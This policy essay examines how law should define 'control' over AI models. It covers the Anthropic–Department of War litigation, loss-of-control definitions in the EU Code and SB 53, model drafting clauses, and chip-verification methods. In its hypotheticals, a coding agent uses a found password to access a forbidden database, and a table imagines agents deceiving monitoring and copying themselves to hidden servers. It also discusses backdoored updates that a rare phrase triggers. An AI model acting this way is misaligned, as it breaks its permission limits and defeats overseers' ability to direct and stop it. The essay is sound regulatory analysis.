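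As a second safeguard, the bill required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This would have helped if a developer refused to stop a dangerous training run or had lost the ability to, but it would have done nothing about a finished model on somebody's own machines.

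Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, mainly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. The veto therefore does not show whether he objected to the shutdown clause.

Later laws have mostly dropped or weakened the idea. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, requires large developers to publish how they would respond to a critical safety incident, but not to be able to shut anything down. The AI Act divides responsibility among several parties. From December 2027 at the earliest, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, and a provider whose system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The European Commission can also ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

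Unlike SB 1047, the Act doesn't require model developers to show before training that a shutdown would work. The Commission could therefore ask a publisher to recall weights that the publisher has no way to recall.

### Whether Anthropic could switch off Claude Gov

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War concerned the third column of the table. The Department's account of what Anthropic could do to an installed model changed during the California case.

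In a memorandum of 2 March 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. In a declaration signed on 17 March, he called this reasonably likely. S&P Global reported that, at a hearing that month, Anthropic's lawyer told the court the company could not alter a model once it was on government systems, and that the government's lawyer did not dispute this. In his next declaration, dated 24 March, Michael discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the Department was arguing that it feared "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliver a new version with hidden flaws, and that real-time access was not its "true concern".

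Anthropic's evidence was mostly technical. A Claude model is static once delivered, and the company can't patch it like ordinary software. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Department then test with prompts that imitate real work. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes block it. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives prompts a risk score but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that the company repeated its main point in its April brief to the appeals court in Washington.

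Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found this evidence unrebutted. She noted that the Department decides when a new model goes into use and had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a flaw planted in an update. Many other suppliers could also try to hide something in an update.

That is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic was unusually dangerous, but it is less reassuring about updates in general, because a flaw that only a rare phrase triggers could pass any test built on expected prompts. A buyer who can refuse an update controls when the model changes, but may have much less control over what the change contains.

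### Whether terms of use amount to control

The Department also argued that Anthropic's contract terms gave the company power over military decisions, and Michael's memorandum called the terms an "operational veto". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits on surveillance or autonomous warfare. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, which allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

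A contract term is a weak form of control because it works only if the customer chooses to obey it. Anthropic's only practical remedy for a breach, if it ever learned of one, was to refuse to supply the next model. The telephone call is a harder case, because a supplier that grants or refuses exceptions during an operation takes part in the decision, provided that the military waits for the answer.

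Unlike contractual restrictions, restrictions trained into the model operate whether or not the customer respects the contract. They were central to the September ruling for the government. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". A defence system that relied on Claude might therefore "fail to engage". The majority added that such restrictions had already stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. In a mild example from the California record, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem.

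The majority gave the statute's word "manipulate" a broad meaning that includes arranging, operating or controlling something, whatever the motive, according to Anthropic's petition, which The Vanguard USA describes in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Congress meant hostile or deceptive acts, and warned that contractors would now have to accept the government's terms or risk being designated a security threat.

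The majority's reading creates a problem for anyone who wants developers to keep control of their deployed systems. National Law Review points out that the government could now designate a software company a supply chain risk merely because it can push updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their systems, and the EU's liability directive treats the power to update as a reason to hold a manufacturer responsible. A developer that keeps these powers to satisfy a safety law could therefore be designated a supply chain risk when it sells to the American military.

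Removing the supplier's continuing powers isn't a complete defence either, since the Department could exclude Anthropic just for how it trained its models. A buyer worried about trained refusals needs a list of them and time to test the model, while one worried about continuing powers needs to know who holds the keys and controls the update channel.

### Where the litigation stands

The two rulings came from separate cases. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains that challenges under the broader procurement statute go directly to the D.C. Circuit, which was therefore not reviewing Lin's decision. Both rulings remain in effect as of early December 2026. Lin's ruling removed the designation under the narrower statute, but neither it nor her March preliminary injunction required the Department to use Claude. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Department keep Claude out of its own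 systems and contractors' work for it.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, either before the same panel or the full court. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed a full rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because the circuit has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the court decides, it would be unwise to base a definition on the panel's reading of "manipulate".

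### Who has to lose control

Anthropic could not stop Claude Gov, but the Department could, so few people would call that a loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI likewise describes loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under this description, control is lost when people in general lose that ability, even if nobody is hurt. If a thief steals a model and runs it competently, humans still control that copy, although the developer does not.

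SB 53 uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. Developers must report a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law's definition of catastrophic risk is more specific about whose control is lost. It includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

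Because "loses control" is undefined, someone could argue that a developer loses control of any weights it publishes and must report every later injury. A court would more likely read the phrase alongside the evasion clause and apply it only when the model itself escapes control.

Suppose a company forbids a coding agent to touch its customer database. The agent finds a password in an old file, uses it to finish its task and records this in its log. An engineer reads the log and stops the agent a minute later.

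Whether the company had lost control under the Code depends on how the word "or" is read. If losing any one of the three abilities is enough, the company had lost control to some extent, because it could stop the agent but couldn't reliably direct it. If people must lose all three, it had not. The first reading is better, because under the second, nothing counts as loss of control until nobody can stop the agent, which is too late for a warning. Under either reading, the Code treats loss of control as a risk for developers to assess, and the episode would be evidence in that assessment. The episode would need to be reported only if it also counted as a serious incident, such as a major security breach.

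Under SB 53 the developer has nothing to report, because nobody was injured. Small changes to the story give different results:

| What happens | A loss of control under the Code? | A reportable incident under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the password and the engineer stops it | Yes, if losing one ability is enough | No |
| It hides the login from the customer only | Yes, on the same reading | No |
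| It deceives its developer's monitoring | Yes, on the same reading | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| It copies itself to servers that nobody can find, and no one is hurt | Yes | Only if it also deceived the developer in that way |
| A thief runs stolen weights and someone is injured | No | Yes, as a theft of weights, if the theft led to the injury |

The fourth row is the most troubling. People have lost the ability to stop a copy of the model, yet California may receive no report until someone is injured. The Code does better because its duty to report self-exfiltration doesn't depend on an injury. California could fix this without attracting many trivial reports by requiring a report whenever nobody can stop a running copy.

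### Statements that humans must keep control

Companies and governments made several promises about human control in the autumn of 2026, but most of these promises did not define the term. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September, came closest to a definition. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code would require the company's models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than get around a rule. The coding agent would have broken the second requirement as soon as it used the password, even though the engineer could still stop it.

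The draft covers only Microsoft's own models, and the company had not yet trained any of them on it. The draft is also mainly a standard for how a model behaves, so a law would still have to determine whose orders count. The Next Web reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in October that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. The supplier and the customer of a model like Claude Gov might each want to choose that person.

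The American and Chinese accounts of the November talks between Presidents Trump and Xi are much vaguer, and they differ. Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without describing them, while the Chinese account committed both countries to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

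None of these accounts defines control, and they may not concern the same thing. A person can be involved in a decision but have very little control over it, as when someone hurriedly approves military targets. "Human control" also doesn't specify which humans, so a government could treat its own authority over AI companies as sufficient.

On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office announced four subjects for the compact: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These suggest what control might require in practice, but the announcement does not define the term.

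There is a good case for stating a principle without a definition in a first agreement. Governments that would argue for years over a definition, as they have over autonomous weapons, can still accept a principle, and others can then publicly hold them to it. A definition written in 2027 might also suit only that year's systems. If it required an operator able to switch off a model, for example, it might fit a chatbot in one data centre but not thousands of agents working for different companies. A weak definition could be worse than none, because states would treat it as the most that anyone may ask of them.

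An undefined term works best when the promise is narrow. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They didn't define "control", but they named the decision it applied to, so each side knew roughly what the other had promised. A promise to "keep AI under human control" is less clear because it doesn't specify any decision.

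The argument for vagueness is weakest where an agreement creates duties. If the Manchester Compact requires countries to disclose incidents in which people lose control of an AI system, officials will need to know whether the coding agent's use of a borrowed password counts as one. It would on one reading of the European Code, but not under California's law. The compact could leave "human control" undefined in its opening principle and still define the incidents that countries must disclose.

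## Writing a definition and testing it on hard cases

Officials often have to apply a definition of control quickly and with incomplete records. A drafter can prepare for this by making nine decisions in a set order, because each one narrows later choices.

1. State the job. The clause can begin "for the purpose of deciding", followed by the duty, attribution or licence that depends on the answer.
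2. Name the object, which may be the weights, the chips, the rented capacity or the running service. For weights, it should be a particular copy, not the model in general.
3. List the powers that matter. A duty to stop a model requires the power to stop it, while a licence rule is mainly about the power to read and copy.
4. Choose a formal test, a functional test or a mixture.
5. Say whether unused power counts. It usually should for duties and licences, which apply before anything has gone wrong, but not for attribution.
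6. Provide for joint control. The text should state whether people who can act only together have control, and which of them must act first.
7. Set the moments when control begins and ends. A company that throws away its only password while the model keeps running should not escape its duties that way.
8. Fix the evidence and the burden of proof, including who must keep the records and who loses if they are missing.
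9. Provide for updating any numbers, by naming who may change them, how often and on what basis.

### Wording to borrow from property law

Lawyers have already had to define control over cryptocurrency, which nobody can physically hold. England's Law Commission, which proposes legal reforms, treats control as a matter of fact. According to JD Supra's *Law Commission's final report on digital assets*, control is the ability to exclude people from a thing or give them access to it, and to use it.

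DLA Piper's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026) explains a distinction that a British expert panel drew in March 2026. Knowing the password to a bank account is not genuine control, because deleting an entry in the bank's ledger doesn't cancel the bank's debt. The holder of a cryptocurrency's private key does have control, because they can move the asset whatever a court decides. For AI, a drafter could ask whether somebody else can easily reverse what a person does. An administrator who can switch off a model has very little control over it if the owner can restart it a minute later.

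The New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* (2026), a statute, defines control more exactly. To control a record, a person needs the power to enjoy "substantially all the benefit" of it, and exclusive power to keep others from that benefit and to transfer control. The system must also let the person readily identify themselves as having these powers, for instance with a cryptographic key. This identification requirement would suit AI well, because a host that receives an emergency order to stop a model must know whether the order is genuine.

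The word "exclusive" would not suit a definition of control over model weights. Once a thief had a copy, neither the thief nor the developer would have exclusive control, so neither would legally control the model. The statute's rules on shared power are more useful, as the case below shows.

A drafter can find a model for presumptions of control in the American law on investment companies. OpenJurist's *15 USC 80a2* defines control as the power to exercise "a controlling influence" over a company's management or policies. The law presumes that an owner of more than 25 percent of the voting shares has control and that anyone with less does not. Evidence can rebut either presumption.

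### Three illustrative clauses

These three clauses are only illustrations. Each is meant to specify who must stop a copy of a powerful model when a regulator orders it.

> *Illustration 1, the title clause.* A person controls a copy of a model if the person owns or physically possesses its weights or the chips on which it runs.

> *Illustration 2, the power clause.* A person controls a copy of a model if the person can, alone or with others, decide whether and how anyone runs, copies, changes or stops it, even if the person never uses that power.

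> *Illustration 3, the presumption clause.* The regulator shall presume that a person controls a copy of a model if the person holds all or part of a key needed to decrypt it, operates the chips that run it, or owns more than 25 percent of the votes in a company that does either. The person may rebut the presumption by proving that they lack the power described in Illustration 2. The regulator may prove that anyone else has that power.

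### One model, four parties and three states

Suppose a developer in state X trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A company in state Y hosts it on 10,000 chips that the company owns. The weights are encrypted, and the chips must fetch a new key from the developer every day. A reseller fine-tunes the model through the developer's service and sells the result under its own name. The fine-tuned version is a separate copy on the same chips, and the reseller can withdraw it at any time. A ministry in state Z uses the reseller's version over a network.

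The host can stop the model at once by turning off the machines, and the developer can stop it within a day by refusing the next key. The title clause covers both because the developer owns the weights and the host possesses the file and the chips, but this is partly luck. If the host leased the chips from a financing vehicle, the clause would cover the financing vehicle too, although it may have no access to the building. The clause misses the reseller unless the reseller owns the altered weights.

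The power clause covers the developer, the host and the reseller. Read literally, it also covers the ministry, which decides whether and how it uses the model. But if the regulator ordered the ministry to stop the copy, the ministry could only log off, which would leave the copy running.

The presumption clause covers the developer because of its key and the host because of its chips. The reseller falls outside the listed facts, so the regulator would have to prove that the reseller can withdraw its version. That should be easy if the contract gives the reseller a withdrawal button.

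A test based on computation would do worse with the reseller, which could remove every safeguard in an afternoon. Under the European Commission's one-third guideline, a modification of this model would need about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations to count. If the 10,000 chips were H100s working at half their maximum 8-bit speed, the reseller would need all of them for about 195 days to reach that threshold.

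The clauses identify companies and public bodies, but not the responsible states. A treaty would need another article requiring state Y to enforce an order against the host and state X to enforce one against the developer.

### Changing the facts

**The landlord.** The host rents its building from a landlord who can cut off the electricity. The power clause covers the landlord because cutting the electricity would stop the model, along with everything else in the building. It would cover the electricity company for the same reason. Neither should have a standing duty to stop a model, though a law might reasonably require the landlord to let inspectors in.

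In a split-key arrangement, the developer gives half of the key to an escrow company, and the chips need both halves to run the model. Neither company can run the model alone, but either can stop it by withholding its half. If the clause required sole power to run the model, both companies could deny having control, so the clause covers power held "alone or with others".

The New York statute also deals with a harder version, in which the escrow company secretly kept the developer's half of the key as well as its own. The company could then act alone, but the developer would still need the company. Under the statute, the developer would have no exclusive power and therefore no control, which is the right answer here too. If there are three key holders and any two can unlock the model, no single holder can prevent the unlocking by refusing. The duty then has to fall on all three, with one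 named to start the process.

**A stolen copy.** An employee of the developer steals the decrypted weights, keeps them on a drive and runs them on rented chips abroad. The title clause covers the thief, but it also covers the developer, which still owns the stolen copy but can't reach it. The power clause covers the thief and the new host. It applies to each copy separately, so it correctly leaves out the developer. The presumption clause covers the new host, but it doesn't cover the thief until the regulator proves the thief's power, because the thief needs no key and doesn't operate the chips. Adding "or possesses decrypted weights" to the presumption clause's list would fix that.

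If a developer publishes a model's weights, the title clause makes the developer responsible for stopping every copy. The other two clauses make whoever runs each copy responsible for stopping it. The developer should still be responsible for the decision to publish, but under a separate rule.

In one hard case, the host is a subsidiary whose parent has 80 percent of the votes. An outside investor has the other 20 percent and can veto ending any large contract. The parent is presumed to have control and the investor is not, but the regulator could use the veto to prove that the investor has control too. Because the investor can block a shutdown but cannot carry one out, it should not have a duty to stop the model. The law should instead provide that no veto is valid against a regulator's order.

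Minority control is also where a broad functional test is likely to meet the most resistance. Laster (2026), in *How To Evaluate Non-Majority Control*, describes two schools among judges in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated. One took a formal approach and regularly dismissed claims against minority shareholders early. The other took a functional approach, considering many sources of influence, and dismissed fewer. Critics attacked the functional approach as novel, and their campaign contributed to an amendment that defined "controlling stockholder" in formal terms. A drafter who wants a functional test to last should include worked examples of investors who pass and fail it.

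| Party | Title clause | Power clause | Presumption clause | Should it have to stop the copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with the keys | Yes | Yes | Presumed | Yes |
| Host | Yes | Yes | Presumed | Yes, and first |
| Reseller | Only if it owns the altered weights | Yes | If proved | Yes, for its own version |
| Ministry | No | Yes, read literally | If proved | No, only its own use |
| Landlord | No | Yes, read literally | If proved | No |
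| Holder of half the key | No | Yes | Presumed | Yes, by withholding its half |
| Thief on rented chips | Yes | Yes | If proved | Yes |
| Developer, for stolen or published copies | Yes | No | No | No, but it has other duties |
| Person running a downloaded copy on their own chips | Yes | Yes | Presumed | Yes |
| Investor with 20 percent and a veto | No | Yes | If proved | No, but it must not block the order |

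The presumption clause gives the best results, but its last sentence repeats the power clause's mistakes about the landlord and the ministry. One more sentence would correct both: *a person does not control a copy merely by being able to end their own use of it, or by supplying a building, electricity or a network connection.* The law should then name the host to act first, since it can act fastest, and the developer to act second.

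### Evidence that exists now

Contracts show who has the right to decide, and a regulator can usually get them by asking, but they are weak evidence of who has actual power. For example, Anthropic's contract forbade uses of Claude Gov that the company could neither see nor stop.

Access logs and bills are better evidence of who ran or changed a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on chips, and lists cloud companies' billing records and physical inspections among those ready for use. The billing records already show chip-hours, power use and network traffic. But each company has records only of its own customers, and no billing records cover machines that a developer owns and runs itself.

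Software can also infer from such data whether chips are training an AI model. In one set of tests that Ansari reports, it was 95 percent accurate across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work, so its results justify asking questions but don't prove what the chips are doing.

Records should show who created each key, who holds it and who can replace it. A live test is more convincing than records. The developer withholds the daily key from a test copy while inspectors watch whether the copy stops. The host should run the same test with the power switch. These two tests would settle most of the case above before any emergency.

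### Checking where the chips are

A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a request that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within four milliseconds proves that the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. This may not be enough to show which side of a border the chip is on, so the method needs many servers. Ansari cites an estimate of several dozen, costing less than $1 million over several years.

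In April 2026 Ansari rated this method as near-term. Nvidia has since moved faster than that rating suggests. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company will require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies chips' identity and location and already covers more than 100,000 of them. The tool's use in ordinary data centres doesn't show how well it would resist a determined smuggler.

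According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), a trade association to which Nvidia belongs called the location requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply. Nvidia did not confirm this. The bill accepts inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last committee chair whose consent was needed agreed to add the bill to the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act is not yet law.

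No single method is enough. Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that timing checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and that a company could use AI to fake a video inspection. But inspectors don't need to visit every rack. If the host had secretly moved 500 of its 10,000 chips, inspectors who looked for 59 of the 10,000, chosen at random by serial number, would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). This supports the view of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which concludes in *export controls* that timing checks with a small number of inspections would probably work best.

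Location is also limited proof, because it doesn't show who is using the chips. The Chip Security Act also wouldn't enable anyone to switch off a chip found in the wrong place.

### What attestation can and cannot prove

Hardware attestation is a signed report from a chip about its own state, such as which software it has loaded. Nvidia's H100 can produce one using keys built in at the factory. If the daily key is released only to chips that send a satisfactory report, the developer has good evidence that the host is running the approved version in protected memory.

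Ansari considers attestation near-term if it builds on these commercial features, but thinks a version that could withstand a government with physical access to the chips still needs research. Ansari also reports that protected computing on Nvidia's chips did not yet work across several chips, which a model of this size would need. Proposals to make training impossible without several governments' cryptographic approval are further off and have no prototype.

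*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about treaties. It finds that plausible methods could form up to six redundant layers of checks, so one failure need not defeat the whole system. However, much of the necessary hardware and software is not yet secure against an adversary.

A second paper by the same author, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), finds that commercial technology is in use for 15 of 20 ways to monitor or restrict running models, but rates none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. If the ministry in state Z moved the model to its own servers, state X would have to rely heavily on the ministry's word. The ratings are mainly one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. The paper also finds that fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model while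 leaving the platform's external controls in place. Evidence about the reseller's version should therefore come from the host's systems, not from the developer's tests of the original.

Even a perfect attestation that the host's chips are running version three would not prove who may order a change to version four. A statute should therefore accept attestation as evidence alongside contracts and key records, but should not make control depend on it.

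Someone also has to check the evidence. Avellar notes that BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and that no system exists for accrediting private auditors. Until one does, the burden of proof should fall on the companies that hold the records. Judges will also need help. DLA Piper recounts a 2026 case about stolen bitcoin in which an English judge, who had received no detailed technical analysis, said that bitcoin storage was "not a familiar area".

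### Keeping the numbers current

The presumption clause applies to "a powerful model", which a real law would have to define, probably with a computing threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a panel of experts regularly revise such thresholds, using tests of what models can do. For example, if a new model matched the best earlier one with half the computation, the panel could cut a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to 5 × 10²⁵.

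According to Ansari's paper on hardware, other researchers want to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Lowering a threshold keeps the law applying to the same level of ability as training becomes more efficient, while raising it keeps the law focused on the few most advanced developers. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold but gives no formula. A drafter should state which of these aims the threshold serves, or people will argue about it again at every revision.

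No threshold on training compute can account for abilities that a model gains from extra computation during use. *Beyond Training* gives an example in which a model trained with 10²⁴ operations matches one trained with 10²⁶ by working longer on each problem or making many attempts. The law therefore also needs a power to bring particular models under the definition by name when tests show they are dangerous.

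### Signs that a definition will fail

The easiest fault to find is circular wording, as in the definition of "affiliate" in California's and New York's laws on frontier models. Drafters can fix it by replacing "control" in the definition with verbs such as *run*, *copy* and *stop*.

A definition has a second fault if two parties can each use it to deny control. To find this fault, the drafter can give the text to a different lawyer for each party and ask for the best argument that the client falls outside the definition. If the lawyers for both key holders succeed, nobody has to act. The definition is too broad if even the landlord's lawyer fails.

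Drafters also need to look for ways around thresholds. Under the American rule on remote access, for example, a customer can stay below the limit by renting from several unconnected data centres. A law can discourage this by counting the total that a customer and its affiliates rent from all data centres, but then the customer has to report that total, because no single host can see it.

The worst fault is a duty that nobody can perform, such as recalling weights that strangers have downloaded. A drafter can find this fault by asking the person named in the clause to perform the duty on an ordinary working day while the regulator watches. For example, a host could be asked to stop a test copy of the model. If the host can't, the drafter should change the duty, assign it to someone else or forbid the deployment until somebody can perform it.
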